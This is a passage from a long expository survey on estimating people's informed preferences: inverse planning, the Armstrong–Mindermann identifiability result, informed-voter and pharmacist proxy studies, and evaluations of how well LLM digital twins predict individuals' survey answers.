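Each of these users has a 73% chance of choosing A three years in a row, so the record gives the assistant no reason to favour one explanation over another. If the assistant started out thinking the explanations were equally likely, it should still think so, and its estimate of the chance that the user would choose B if informed stays at 69%. Forty more years of choosing plan A would not change this estimate, as long as the user's beliefs stayed the same.

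Rawat and Rust explain why this happens in general. Choices reveal only differences in the total value of the options, and that total combines what people want, what they expect to happen, and how much they care about the future. As an extreme example, one could score each action by the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This score fits the record perfectly, but it can give wrong predictions once conditions change, as they do when the person becomes informed.

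Economists often resolve this ambiguity by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. In the health plan example, this would be a serious mistake, because it rules out both users with false beliefs and leaves only the one who hates monthly premiums. The assistant would then conclude that the user wants A and would still want it if informed.

### Inferring beliefs along with wants

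An alternative is to let the model consider that the person may be mistaken. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for an imaginary person walking across a grid of streets to find lunch. Their program works in three steps:

1. It lists many possible people, who differ in how much they like each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, how strongly they favour immediate pleasure, whether they foresee their own temptations and how randomly they act.
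2. For each possible person, it works out how likely that person would be to take the route it observed.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to find which possible people best explain the route:

P(person | choices) ∝ P(choices | person) × P(person)

Other researchers call this approach inverse planning, because it runs a model of planning backwards, from actions to the wants and beliefs behind them.

In one case, the walker takes a long way round and ends up at a vegetarian café. They may have wanted to avoid passing a donut shop that would have tempted them. Or they may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed, in which case the café was their second choice. The program weighs both explanations by estimating the walker's beliefs and preferences together. The higher the probability it assigns to the walker having believed the noodle shop was open, the higher its estimate of how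 much they like noodles.

In another case, the walker ends up at a donut shop on two days out of three and at the café on the other. Under a standard model, the walker prefers donuts and the café visit is noise. The program gives a 59% chance that they prefer the café, because someone who likes the café more may still give in when a donut is nearby. Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% also thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is weak evidence that most people make the same inference.

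A more basic limit of the comparison is that the walker was invented, so the only available standard was what onlookers thought. Onlookers can all be wrong about a real person. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority for later work.

Given the insurance record, this kind of program would report that the user may have expected small bills, misunderstood the deductible or needed low payments. It would not confidently infer that the user likes A just because they chose it three times. But it can only find mistakes that its designer listed. When several explanations fit the choices equally well, the result depends entirely on how likely the designer initially thought each one was.

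The idea has since spread to the training of language models. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that modelling people's systematic errors improves estimates of what they want. It criticises methods that give less weight to every answer in a situation where people tend to be biased, since some people will have avoided the bias. An assistant that ignored all past insurance choices because most people misread deductibles would make the same mistake, since it would discard the choices of people who had read them correctly.

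### The Armstrong–Mindermann result

It would be convenient if an AI with enough data could work out the list of mistakes for itself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it can't. (Armstrong also proposed the one-step hypotheticals.)

They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R contains what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's reasoning, including false beliefs and biases. The policy π is what the person does in every possible situation, so

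p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the AI already knows a person's policy, π, perfectly and ask whether it can infer the person's wants, R. Without further assumptions it can't, because any R is compatible with π when paired with a planner that ignores R and simply outputs π. They also apply an earlier theorem to show that if an AI can't narrow down a person's wants, then whatever it does on their behalf, there is some possible set of wants for which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome.

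Scientists usually prefer the simplest of competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest, because a few lines of code can build each of them from π, a description of how the person acts in each situation.

| Explanation | What the user wants | How the user reasons | Advice that follows |
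|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule | Any plan will do |
| Flawless | To do exactly what they do | Never makes a mistake | Take A |
| Perverse | The opposite of what they do | Always makes a mistake | Avoid A |

Even a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour has an opposite that is nearly as simple and fits just as well. Behaviour that fits a person who wants to save money and is fairly good at it also fits a person who wants to waste money and is bad at it to the same degree. Reversing both the goal and the skill adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

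Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that the true explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones is less secure, and they offer it as a conjecture. They reason that a realistic account of a person has to include details such as the size of each bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person's view can change from day to day. The conjecture seems plausible, but even if it is false, an AI could not use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or its opposite.

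Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice matches his bet instead of folding. Perhaps she wants to win his money and has calculated that he is unlikely to hold the tens. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he does hold them. These wants are opposites in this game, but each would lead her to match the bet when combined with a different belief about Bob's cards.

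The policy π covers every situation, including the one in which the user has just read a briefing about the $4,000 medicine. An AI that knew π would therefore know what the user would choose after every possible briefing, but it couldn't tell from behaviour alone which briefings inform the user and which manipulate them. So the result doesn't prevent an AI from estimating a choice under conditions that someone has specified. A real assistant, however, knows only a small part of π and needs assumptions about the user's wants and beliefs to predict the rest.

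Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the situation is hopeless, because people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that don't come from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. One is that most people would rather pay $3,140 than $5,200 for the same care. Another is Allcott and Taubinsky's assumption that their lightbulb screens did nothing but inform people. Even asking the user what they want depends on a normative assumption, because an answer is also behaviour and the assistant has to assume that it is usually sincere.

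### Longer records and hidden mistakes

More recent work looks at particular kinds of mistakes and asks whether a longer record would expose them. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a simulated user who repeatedly picks among options, sees whether each pick succeeds or fails, and gradually comes to favour the ones that seem to work. A biased user misperceives some of the results. If μ is an option's true success rate, u is the chance that the user sees a success as a success, and v is the chance that they see a failure as a success, then the option appears to succeed at the rate

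ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose an option works 40% of the time, but the user sees every success correctly and remembers half of the failures as successes. The success rate the user remembers, ν, is then 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 70%. This user will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option works 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that nobody can tell these two users apart from their choices alone, however many they see. In their simulations, statistical classifiers given up to 800 choices per user identified the biased users 50% of the time, no better than chance.

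The proof assumes that the observer doesn't know how well the options work. When Biechy and colleagues let an observer see the true outcomes, it could tell the users apart. This matters in practice because an assistant can often look up the facts. It can find out what plan A covers and what the user paid last year, then check whether the user's choices make sense given those facts.

Biechy and colleagues also tested a way to detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount bad news about something one already favours. They made a favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a biased user keeps choosing it. In simulation, reliably telling the two apart took 16 to 27 rounds. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that the test would be far too disruptive for real people and say that nobody should fabricate outcomes. An honest assistant could instead show the user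 a real bill and see whether they reconsider, though no experiment here tested that on people.

Inattention causes a similar problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. If half of all users choose A and half choose B, a standard model concludes that the plans are about equally good. But one plan may be $2,060 better for nearly everyone, with the reason on page 14 of a document that few people open. Xing describes the choice by

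log odds of choosing A = default + attention × (true value of A − true value of B)

where the default covers influences such as which plan comes first on the page. If attention is close to zero, choices say almost nothing about value. Halving the attention that people pay roughly quadruples the number of choices needed to find out which option they would prefer after careful thought, and this assumes that the researcher has separated attention from the other influences.

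Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose plan X is best for everyone, Y is second best and Z is worst, and people compare each pair 100 times.

| Comparison | Times people choose the better plan |
|---|---|
| X or Y | 60 |
| X or Z | 60 |
| Y or Z | 88 |

In every pairing, most people choose the better plan, but the difference between Y and Z is much easier to notice. Plan X wins 120 comparisons and Y wins 128, so the standard model ranks Y first. More comparisons of the same kind would only make this wrong ranking look more certain. Xing's analysis of votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, found patterns that no single ranking score could produce. Uneven attention would produce such patterns, although differences in taste could too.

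A user can also correct their mistakes over time. Someone who has paid a $4,000 bill under plan A may well choose differently next year. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from a person who is still learning which options they like. If the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can do well by simply assuming that whatever the person did last is what they like best. The observer's total loss is then at most slightly larger than the person's.

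However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can't generally recover how much such a person prefers one option to another, which limits what it can infer about a new choice with different prices. The good result also needs many rounds of choice and feedback. A user who picks a health plan once a year and never sees what the other plan would have cost them might take decades to learn what a film viewer learns in a month. Still, an assistant guessing from a record should usually give more weight to recent choices, especially those made after an expensive year.

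### Evidence that separates the explanations

An assistant can learn more from a user's past choices if it already knows either what the user wanted or what they believed. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win, so their choices of where to serve reveal what they believe about their chances. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) uses the same approach to infer people's beliefs from their yes-or-no answers in experiments, taking the reward for a correct answer as known. An assistant usually needs to do the reverse and infer what users want from what they believe. Even a rough sign of what the user knew would help, such as whether they had ever opened the page that lists the deductible. Xing suggests that response times and eye movements could also show how carefully people compared the options.

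Choices that the same person made with different information are more useful still. Suppose that in the third year an employer's website told the user about the $4,000 medicine and showed the yearly total for each plan, and the user still chose A. In the table of three users, the one who hates monthly premiums would do this 90% of the time, and the two with false beliefs would do it about 2% of the time. This choice would raise the probability that the user hates premiums from 33% to 97%. Any number of choices made without the totals would have left it at 33%. The calculation assumes that the user understood the totals and that the list of three explanations is complete.

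Rawat and Rust cite a related theorem about people who make a series of decisions. If researchers observe someone in two environments where actions have different enough consequences, they can work out almost completely what that person wants. But the theorem requires knowing what the person believed about those consequences, and those beliefs are in doubt here.

Such evidence is rare for any one person, because most people's records cover few choices and little variation in what they knew. Developers can pool many people's records, but Aouad and colleagues show that the usual way of fitting a single model to everyone gives more influence to people whose choices are uncertain than to those who choose consistently. Someone who would pick either plan half the time affects the model much more than someone who picks B 99% of the time. If the consistent choosers are the ones who understand the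 deductible, the model will give too little weight to informed choices. A developer who wants to estimate informed choices could instead look for well-informed people and give their choices more weight.

### What would informed voters choose?

An informed proxy is a better-informed person, otherwise similar to the user, whose choice stands in for the user's informed choice. Political scientists have used this idea for decades to estimate how people would vote if they knew more about politics. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023), in *As We Like It*, describe the method in four steps:

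1. Give a sample of voters a short quiz on politics and use the answers to score their knowledge.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts each person's vote from their knowledge and their background, such as age, income and education.
3. Raise everyone's knowledge score to the maximum and leave their background as it is.
4. Use the model to predict everyone's vote again. The difference between this result and the actual one is the information effect.

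The method compares more and less informed people with the same background, rather than simply counting the votes of people who did well on the quiz, who tend to be richer and better educated than the rest. If 30% of poorly informed retired women in a certain income group voted for a party, and 40% of well-informed women in the same group did, the model estimates that each of the poorly informed women would have about a 40% chance of voting for that party if she were well informed.

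Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen estimated how Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union would have gone if every voter had been fully informed. Leave won the actual vote with 51.9%. They used a 2017 survey of 2,067 people that included six true-or-false questions, such as whether polling stations close at 10 pm and whether Parliament has about 100 members. They counted the 26% who answered all six correctly as fully informed. Their model estimated that Leave would have received 41.3% if everyone had been that informed, which is 10.6 points lower and would have reversed the result.

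This is a large effect for this kind of research. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen report that Larry Bartels, who did influential early work with the method, found effects of 2 to 5 points in US presidential elections. Studies of elections in Canada, Sweden and the European Parliament found average effects of 2.3 to 3.5 points. The better-informed electorates in these studies did not consistently favour one side of politics.

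Effects on particular policy questions can be larger. *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) summarises Althaus's simulations of American public opinion, in which full information changed support for a policy by 6.5 points on average. The simulated public was less conservative on social and environmental questions but more conservative on moral questions and on the limits of government. The average change for individuals was about twice as large, at 12.8 points, because some individual changes were in opposite directions and cancelled out in the total. This individual figure is a change in predicted probability, not an observed change in people's views after they learned about politics.

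Ahlstrom-Vij goes further and proposes that a country might count the votes that a model predicts its citizens would have cast if informed. An assistant that acts on a user's estimated informed choice does something similar on a small scale. Both depend on how accurate the estimates are.

### Are informed people otherwise the same?

The method relies on the strong assumption that knowledge is the only relevant difference between informed people and similar uninformed people. Suppose a group of people with the same age, income and education are choosing between insurance plans A and B. Some are cautious and the rest are relaxed. Regardless of what they know, 80% of the cautious people and 30% of the relaxed people pick B. Cautious people also read more about insurance, so they make up 80% of the well informed but only 20% of the poorly informed.

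Among the well informed, 70% pick B (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), compared with 40% of the poorly informed (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3). The method would give an estimated effect of 30 percentage points towards B, although information has no effect in this example. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warned about the same kind of hidden trait in the data used to train language models.

Something similar could easily have happened in the referendum study. People who follow politics closely may trust institutions more, or have friends who do, and that could affect both their quiz scores and their votes. The researchers adjusted for gender, age, income, education, ethnicity, religion, social class and marital status, but they couldn't adjust for everything. The survey also measured knowledge a year after the vote, and the result may have led some people to take more interest in politics by then.

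Adjusting for a trait can hide part of information's effect on the vote if information changes the trait and the trait changes the vote. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen think party loyalty is such a trait, since people may change parties when they learn what each one stands for, so they ran the model with and without it. Support for Leave fell to 42.2% with party loyalty held fixed and to 41.3% without, so adjusting for it made little difference.

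Other decisions made more difference. In the 2022 paper, Ahlstrom-Vij used the same survey with a simpler model, and support for Remain rose from 49.4% to 54.5%, an effect of only 5.1 points. About a point of the gap between the two estimates comes from their starting points. The earlier one compares the model with the votes that people in the survey reported, and the later one compares it with the actual result, in which Remain got 48.1%. Most of the rest presumably comes from how the later model counts knowledge and handles people who didn't vote. Remain wins in both versions, but the size of the effect is imprecise, since it roughly doubles from one reasonable model to the other.

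To estimate which health plan a user would choose if informed, a developer would want to compare the user with informed people of similar age, health and income. The developer should also match them on worry about large bills if that worry is a stable part of what the user wants, but not if people worry less once they understand how a deductible works. Choice data alone can't settle whether to match on worry, so the developer has to make one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

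None of the six quiz questions in the referendum study was about the European Union. Ahlstrom-Vij defends the quiz on the grounds that people who know one fact about politics tend to know many others. Scores on similar quizzes match interviewers' impressions of how informed people are, and correlate with voting and having opinions. But this makes the score a measure of long-term interest in politics, which is more likely than knowledge of a single fact to correlate with hidden differences in values. It also means we can't tell from the study which facts would change anyone's vote, which an assistant needs to know to decide what to tell the user.

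Quizzes also miss knowledge that comes from experience. Someone who has gone hungry knows something about welfare policy that a person with a perfect score may not. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that adjusting for income, race and similar traits preserves this kind of knowledge, because it compares people who have probably had similar experiences. This reply is reasonable for experiences that whole groups share, but weaker for those that such traits don't predict, such as living with a rare disease.

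The estimates also describe a different kind of informed person from the one in an experiment. Althaus argues that being informed takes more than a few days of good material, since people who have followed politics for years have also learned how to interpret new facts. A deliberative poll therefore estimates what people would choose after a weekend of reading and discussion, while the quiz method estimates what they would choose after something closer to a lifetime of following politics. The two could disagree without either being wrong. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen add that telling people the facts might not produce the votes in their model, because people may refuse to believe what they hear. An assistant should remember this if a user reads a briefing and still picks A when the proxies point to B.

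### What pharmacists buy for themselves

Proxies are more convincing when their knowledge bears directly on the choice and the choice costs them money. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues studied such a case in their 2015 paper *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, using shopping records from American households. Shops usually sell brand-name headache remedies next to a cheaper store version with the same active ingredient. The average shopper bought the brand-name version 26% of the time, while pharmacists bought it only 9% of the time.

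The likely explanation is that pharmacists know the two products do the same thing. A shopper who buys the brand would probably buy the store version if they knew this too. The study found a similar pattern among chefs. The share of their spending on staples such as salt and sugar that went to national brands was 12 percentage points lower than for similar people in other jobs.

Pharmacists may still differ from other shoppers in ways that affect what they buy. But such differences are less likely to matter here than in a referendum, since almost everyone who buys a headache remedy wants the same thing from it. The pharmacists' choices are also real purchases, so they don't depend on how honestly people answer a survey. Pharmacists do sometimes buy the brand, so an assistant can use their purchases only to estimate the probability that a given shopper would buy it if informed.

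The same approach would work less well for the health plan, because medical bills differ more from person to person than headaches do. An assistant could find out which plans insurance brokers, who understand deductibles, buy for themselves. But a healthy broker might sensibly choose plan A, and that choice would be weak evidence of what a user who needs a $4,000 medicine would choose. The assistant would have to find brokers with similar bills and a similar ability to pay them, and there may be very few. Researchers who use population data to predict the choices of patients who cannot speak also have to find suitable comparisons, as do developers who ask a language model to predict a person's next answer from that person's record.

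## How well can a language model predict a particular person's answers?

A digital twin is a language model that receives data about one real person and answers new questions as that person would. For example, a developer might give a model the health plan user's insurance history and answers to an old survey, then ask it which plan the user would choose.

The twin's answer predicts C(I₀), the choice the user would make with their present beliefs. If the twin can't predict that this user will ask for plan A, there is little reason to trust its prediction of what they would choose after learning about the $4,000 medicine.

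### How developers build a twin

Most developers put the person's data in the prompt. Park and colleagues had an AI interview each participant for two hours. They then gave a model each transcript, about 6,500 words long, and asked it to answer survey questions as that participant. They also measured how consistently participants answered the same questions when asked again.

Toubia and colleagues used survey answers instead. Their public dataset, Twin-2K-500 (2025), contains 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. The model receives about 128,000 characters of one person's record before it predicts their answer to a new question. A developer could also use a record of behaviour, such as purchases or social media posts.

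Alternatively, developers can fine-tune the model, training it further on people's answers. One fine-tuned model, Centaur, learned from more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in psychology experiments. This teaches a model how people in general behave, so the developer still has to supply data about the individual.

To test a twin, researchers hold back some of the person's answers, put the same questions to the twin and compare.

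### Normalized accuracy

People don't always repeat their own answers, so researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's retest consistency:

normalized accuracy = share of answers the twin predicts correctly ÷ share of answers the person repeats

Suppose a user answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. If the twin predicts 68 of the original answers, its normalized accuracy is 68 ÷ 80, or 0.85. The twin still got 32 of the 100 answers wrong, so 0.85 does not mean that 85% of its predictions were correct. The score can also exceed 1. A twin that always predicts plan A for the earlier user, who picks it nine times in ten, would score 0.90 ÷ 0.82, or 1.10.

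*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that Park and colleagues' agents scored 0.74 on the General Social Survey when given only demographic facts, 0.83 when given only interviews, and 0.86 when given both interviews and survey answers. Scores on other tests were 0.80 for a questionnaire about the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion, and 0.66 for economic games, in which people make decisions about money.

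Guessing the most common answer to each survey question is right 59.3% of the time. People repeat 79.5% of their own answers, so guessing has a normalized accuracy of about 0.75 (59.3% divided by 79.5%), which is no worse than the agents with demographic facts. Converted back to raw accuracy, the interview agents were right about 66% of the time, only about 7 percentage points better than guessing, and agents that also had survey answers were right about 68% of the time. These conversions are approximate because Park and colleagues divided by each person's own consistency.

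The Twin-2K-500 twins had an average accuracy of about 72%, or 88% of the retest level. This score gives partial credit for near misses, so it isn't the share of answers they got exactly right. The original test didn't compare them with twins given only demographic facts, so it couldn't show how much the other answers contributed.

### The Funhouse Mirrors study

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared people's answers with those of their digital twins, which were built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as politics, privacy, news and luxury goods. 1,784 people took part, and their twins answered the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including how likely people were to share an article or apply for a job.

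This study also gave partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each question, Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins' answers rose and fell exactly in step with people's, and 0 would mean that the two sets of answers were unrelated.

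| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The full survey record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of extra answers made no significant difference to accuracy but improved the correlation. To see how, suppose two people with the same demographics rate how little control they feel they have, and one answers 2 out of 7 while the other answers 4. Twins with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, so accuracy is the same, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

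Ranking people correctly is useful to a company that wants to know which customers are most likely to buy something, but less useful to an assistant that has to predict one user's choice. If the twins overstate everyone's dislike of large bills by the same amount, they rank the users perfectly but still predict plan B for some people who would choose plan A.

Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across the questions each person answered. A twin can do well on that measure by predicting which questions get high answers from nearly everyone.

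Peng and colleagues identified five ways in which the twins distorted people's answers:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of the model with no personal data than to those of the person it represented.
- Stereotyping: twins with the full record answered much like twins with only the 14 demographic facts.
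- Representation bias: accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- Ideological bias: twins were more likely than people to agree that others can be trusted, for example, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- Hyper-rationality: on questions with a correct answer, twins tended to show perfect knowledge, although their records included the person's results on tests of reasoning.

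Hyper-rationality is a particular problem for predicting an uninformed choice. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found it in several other models. One test asks people how many African countries there are after showing them a number that tends to pull their guesses up or down. Digital twins built on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases, regardless of the number shown. In another test, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk, but at most 9.4% of the twins refused it in any of the five models with reported figures.

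A twin of the health plan user might similarly understand the deductible perfectly and choose B. That could happen to match the user's informed choice, but it would wrongly predict what the user will ask for. It would also hide the effect of the information, because the twin would choose B both before and after learning about the medicine. Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more promising as well-informed advisers than as copies of people.

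### Predicting everyone's average answer

A model can predict a person's answers fairly accurately without using any information about that person. If 70% of users choose plan A, a model that always predicts A is right 70% of the time, but it never identifies a user who wants B.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested how much of twins' accuracy comes from this. They compared the twins in four datasets with a predictor that gives everyone the average of other people's answers to the question. The predictor did better every time. (Each row uses its own measure of accuracy out of 100, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.)

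| Dataset | Model | Twin | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Funhouse Mirrors studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| A survey on the 2016 US election | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 40 social science experiments | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 |

On Twin-2K-500, predicting the average answer for everyone achieves 92.6% of the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers on a retest, compared with 89.0% for the digital twins in Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of the original test. A normalized accuracy near 90% is therefore no evidence that a model has captured anything about the individual.

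The comparison slightly understates the twins' usefulness, because they can answer a new question, while the average is available only after other people have answered it. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' correlation with people's answers matched that of a conventional statistical model trained on about 180 people's answers to the same question. Twins could therefore spare a developer from collecting those answers, though a developer whose assistant handles thousands of similar requests may already have plenty.

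To measure what twins capture about individuals, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into two parts:

answer = average answer to the question + this person's deviation from it

If people rate their fear of large medical bills at 60 out of 100 on average and the user rates it at 85, the user's deviation is +25. The twins' predictions accounted for 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in these deviations, depending on the dataset. The predictions did contain some personal information, because in the Funhouse Mirrors data the figure was 4.4% when Ahn and colleagues compared each twin with its own person, and almost zero when they paired the twins with other participants.

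Some of the remaining variation is noise that no model could predict. Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variation in their deviations persisted. The twins captured 5.3%, so they missed most of what was stable about each person.

Of the 61.2 points of this stable variation, 6.4 came from people who tend to give higher or lower answers in general. The other 54.8 points were specific to the question, as when someone worries about medical bills but not car repairs. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of this question-specific part, while the twins recovered about 10%. The person's own earlier answer was therefore a better guide than the twins, but an assistant has no such answer for an informed choice that nobody has made.

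Both the data and the model seem to limit how well the twins predict people's answers. Ahn and colleagues gave the same personal records to an ordinary statistical model that could also learn from other people's answers to each question. It explained 15.4% of the deviations in Twin-2K-500, almost three times as much as the twins. The records therefore contain useful information that the language model didn't use, but even the statistical model explained far less than 61.2%.

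Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers made the twins' answers more varied but not more personal. In the Funhouse Mirrors data, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the spread of human answers, but the share of variation they explained through question-specific deviations fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. Fine-tuned twins of 100 health plan users might predict a realistic mix of A and B while being wrong about more of the individual users.

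Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Gets the Kidney?* that models' moral choices also vary too little. They gave models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku 14 choices between two patients who needed a kidney, and repeated the series 60 times with each model. People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time. The models departed from their own usual choices in 0.2% to 6.2% of answers, depending on the model. A predictor that always named the patient most people favour would match about 83% of human answers but would never correctly predict a minority choice.

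The models didn't always share the majority's view. When patients differed only in how many family members depended on them, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour the one with fewer dependants. Describing patient B before patient A changed its preference in 5 of the 14 scenarios. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions brought models' choices closer to the population's. But Keswani and colleagues' kidney experiment, in which models learned from each person's own answers, suggests that people whose answers keep changing would remain hard to predict.

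### Can twins replace human participants?

Many researchers hope to use digital twins to run studies with fewer people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, using 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500 that compare people's answers under two conditions. Their method uses some real answers to correct the twins' errors, then adds predictions for people who haven't answered.

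How much this can help depends on ρ, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers within each condition. With unlimited predictions, the largest possible reduction in a study's statistical uncertainty, measured as variance, is

maximum reduction = ρ²

The median correlation over the 12 experiments was 0.028, which reduces the number of participants needed by less than 0.1%. The highest was 0.26, which reduces it by 6.7%, so a study planned for 100 people would still need about 93. Making up for a 10% shortfall in participants requires a correlation of about 0.32, which none of the experiments reached.

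The twins sometimes reproduced the average result well. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects people, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for twins. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between their answers and their twins' answers was 0.003. The twins predicted which way the wording moves people on average, but not which people had unusual views.

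Wang and colleagues then tested twins on a task that should suit them better. Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. The models had each participant's party and other background facts, which bear directly on these ratings. Correlations were higher, at 0.22 for GPT-5.4, but the best reduction in variance was still only 6.9%.

### When personal data helps

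Personal data is most useful when it is closely related to the question. On Twin-2K-500's ten questions about support for particular policies, the twins captured about a quarter of the stable, question-specific differences between people. On 29 other questions, they captured less than 1%, although the differences between people were almost as stable. Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the records lacked the relevant facts or the model failed to use them. A plausible explanation is that the records include party and ideology, which help predict views on policy, but little that helps predict how someone responds to a puzzle.

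Kinzinger and Hartmann got much better results from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey not designed for building twins. They gave models up to 766 answers from each of 500 people surveyed in 2023 and tested them on 183 other answers. Google's Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 0.788, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 had the highest correlation, 0.590. In one version of Qwen 3, accuracy rose from about 0.65 with no personal data to 0.706 with demographic facts and 0.762 with all the data. Adding survey answers to the demographic facts therefore raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 0.2 in the Funhouse Mirrors study.

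Kinzinger and Hartmann think the German survey contains more information that distinguishes people. The test questions were probably easier too, since about two-thirds concerned migration, housing, work or income, and fewer than 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. A model can often work out roughly what someone earns from a record of their job and home, but it is harder to predict from the same record whether they would pay $120 more a month to avoid a large bill.

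The extra data helped most where the person's answer was hard to guess. Giving the model the full record instead of only demographic facts raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the third of questions that were hardest for the model without personal data, and by 2.2 points on the easiest third. This is encouraging for an assistant, because an average answer serves users with unusual preferences worst.

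Relevance also mattered more than quantity for personality questionnaires, where Zhang and Ma found that a small set of answers closely related to the Big Five traits predicted people's responses nearly as well as their full records did. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use 125 people's Facebook posts to predict their answers to a 60-question personality test. The posts helped only in some cases. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 with the posts and 0.58 without them. Two much smaller models had errors of 0.47 without the posts.

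GPT-4's error also varied widely between people. It was about 0.2 for the quarter of people with the highest openness scores and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. Most people in the sample scored high, so a model could do well on average by predicting high scores for everyone.

Accuracy also depends on how the developer presents the data. In the German study, every model was more accurate with the full list of questions and answers than with a written summary of it. One participant had answered "does not apply at all", the lowest of several levels, to a statement about getting annoyed, and the summary reduced this to "does not react annoyed". But summaries can help if they pick out what is relevant. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), replacing the full Twin-2K-500 record with a learned selection of evidence for each type of question raised the share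 of exact matches from 57.3% to 62.3% in one survey round and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) takes a related approach, sorting each record into the person's background, way of deciding and priorities.

The most relevant data for the health plan user would be their past medical bills, past insurance choices and answers to questions about large bills. A twin given this data might well predict that the user will ask for A again, but a correct prediction would not show whether they hate monthly premiums or have misread the deductible.

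### Do newer models do better?

Newer models have not consistently been better at telling people apart. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results from the older GPT-4.1. Wang and colleagues compared an earlier and a later model from each of three families on the questions about political parties. In every family, the later model came closer to the average human results. But the correlation with individuals' answers rose only from 0.190 with GPT-4.1-mini to 0.222 with GPT-5.4, and it fell from 0.195 with Qwen3.5-27B to 0.187 with Qwen3.8-27B.

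In the German study, letting a model reason before it answered improved the correlation for Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 but hardly changed accuracy, and it made predictions 3 to 21 times slower.

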